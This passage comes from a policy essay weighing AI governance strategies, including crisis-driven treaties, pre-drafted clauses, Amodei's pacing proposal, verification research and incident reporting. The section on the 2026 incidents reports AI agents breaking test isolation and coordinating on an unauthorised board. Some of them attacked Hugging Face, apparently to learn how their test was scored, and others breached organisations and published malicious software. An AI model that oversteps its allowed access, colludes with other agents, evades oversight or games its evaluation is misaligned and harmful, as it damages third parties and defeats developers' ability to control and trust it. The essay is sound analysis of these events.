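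Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments should agree on the structure of a treaty before they need it. When countries amended the Montreal Protocol in 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, an American-led draft had been ready for years. Wilkinson and colleagues would also give national AI safety institutes formal duties in an emergency and set up private channels between governments, like the hotline that followed the Cuban missile crisis. Companies and governments would agree in advance which events should trigger a shutdown or an alert.

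In the terms of the earlier example, such preparation would be worth 0.45 points if there were a 30% chance of a crisis that frightened governments without destroying their ability to respond, if preparation made a good agreement 5 percentage points more likely after such a crisis, and if the agreement removed 30% of the remaining risk. That is more than either the treaty or the standard. If the chance of such a crisis were 15%, preparation would be worth about 0.23 points, and the treaty would come first again.

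The strategy of waiting for a crisis fails if the first great disaster leaves no chance to respond. Someone who expects a superintelligent system to act without warning, and to leave nobody able to stop it, should put the chance of a useful crisis close to zero. Waiting also means accepting the harm the crisis does. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly errors by military AI would recur until a catastrophic one forced a rethink, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price."

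### Did the incidents of 2026 test the theory?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face raised the alarm, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site.

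Developers then disclosed more cases. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) described intrusions dating back to April, which happened because Anthropic had set up its tests incorrectly. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, and Google also reported incidents.

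By early December the response looked like this:

| Legal force | What followed |
|---|---|
| New treaty or US federal statute | None |
| Existing binding law | EU demands for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, with formal proceedings planned |
| Proposed statutes | A bill to ban superintelligence; a Senate plan for a legal duty of care |
| Political agreements | The US–China dialogue and incident channel; the appeal by 22 leaders |
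| Voluntary commitments | The White House accord, the Paris Call and the companies' own pauses |

Some items in the table predate the incidents, including the May meeting between Trump and Xi and the even older series of AI summits. The incident channel, which most resembles a crisis-management mechanism, was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA. Until then, the two sides relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials.

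Congress came closest to a binding response with the Senate plan. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the plan would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bill before the November election.

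Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a much stricter bill on 3 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until a new federal agency set safety rules. A company that broke the ban could be forced to close, and individual developers could go to prison for 20 years. More than 100 Democrats asked the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to cancel the recess, but he sent members home to campaign.

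The election may have changed the odds of AI legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two subjects, it doesn't show how many people were worried about rogue agents and how many about electricity bills. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Republican Senator Ted Cruz said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still expected progress to be difficult, partly because Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry.

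Defenders of the crisis theory can say that the shock was too small, and the four conditions support them. The harm fell on a few organisations, nobody is known to have died, and China had no obvious reason to see itself as a victim too. Investigators explained the July attack within weeks, but people disagreed about whether it showed that the technology was dangerous or that the companies were careless. No international body had the authority to respond. In the United States the president had authority but did not want to use it, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Only the EU, which already had a law and an office to enforce it, used binding powers.

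This explanation is plausible, but it could fit any result, because its supporters can say that any incident that doesn't lead to a treaty was too small. For a fair test, they would have to say in advance how large an incident must be, such as one that causes a hundred deaths or simultaneous damage in the United States and China.

It may also be too early to judge. The United States passed its main banking reform in July 2010, almost two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. But governments can move faster. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, they adopted two binding conventions, one of which requires countries to notify others of accidents that could affect them. By early December, almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, countries had no comparable duty for AI. The 2026 incidents are therefore modest evidence that near misses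 will not be enough to prompt binding rules, and little evidence of how governments would respond to a true disaster.

### Amodei's sequence

The incidents also led Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, to publish a proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. He had come to believe that spending more on safety was not enough, and that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

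In an essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would first work inside the companies. Developers would then coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also praised the essay.

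This order makes sense because companies can admit evaluators without a new law, and evaluators who see models during training may notice problems that an auditor who visits once a year would miss. Their findings could also give each company some evidence that its rivals were slowing down too. That evidence would help most in an assurance game, where each side is willing to hold back if it trusts the others to do so.

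The second step is more difficult. Companies that agree to slow down might break competition law, because they would be limiting what they offer customers. They might also be protecting their lead over smaller rivals. An agreement among American firms would not bind Chinese ones, so the companies would probably need the third step before they could slow down for long. By Amodei's own estimate, the danger could arrive by mid-2027, which would leave very little time for global cooperation if it came last.

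Critics disagree with him from opposite directions. Trump rejected the need for any guardrails. Sanders and Casar want an immediate pause, and the San Francisco protesters did not trust companies to protect the public. Nat Purser, whose research institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight was getting harder as models became more powerful. Later that month, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

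A legislature could keep Amodei's first step and remove its main weakness by requiring companies by law to give the evaluators access. Companies could then no longer withdraw that access when the findings became inconvenient.

### Which measures do several strategies share?

Some work is useful under more than one strategy, so people can support it without first settling which strategy is best. Research on verification is the clearest example. A treaty signed now would need a way to detect forbidden training. Villalobos and Maas want an institution that can check compliance from the start, and Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to invest in monitoring.

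The first calculation left out that verification research can make a treaty more effective, as well as more likely. Suppose a treaty has a 5% chance of adoption even without the research, and better inspection would raise the share of risk the treaty removes from 60% to 70%. The research would then be worth 0.5 points even if it persuaded no government to join. At a 1% chance of adoption, it would be worth 0.1 points. Funders who think a treaty is nearly impossible therefore have much less reason to pay for the research, unless the same tools also help national regulators.

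American and Chinese officials could still object that inspectors would learn their secrets. People who think the danger is exaggerated could object to spending money on policing a limit they do not want.

Incident reporting has even wider uses. Reports would help regulators enforce national laws and let a scientific panel see which failures are common. In an emergency, governments would have some agreed facts to start from, which they lacked during COVID-19. A reporting duty could also become the first detailed rule in a framework convention, because it does not limit what anyone may build.

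Companies may still resist compulsory reports, which could expose them to lawsuits or reveal weaknesses to hackers. Opponents of preventive regulation, such as Adam Thierer, might accept a voluntary system but reject a legal duty. Campaigners for a ban object that a developer can report every accident promptly and keep building the system they want to stop, and that legislators who have just passed a reporting law may feel they have dealt with the problem.

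Writing ready-made treaty clauses takes little effort: a few lawyers and engineers can do it in months. But governments may disown a text they had no part in drafting, and Leicht expects specialists to complain that a short, modular text leaves out the danger they fear most. Developing countries could reasonably ask who wrote the clauses, since many had to live with rules that richer countries had largely settled among themselves after the financial crisis.
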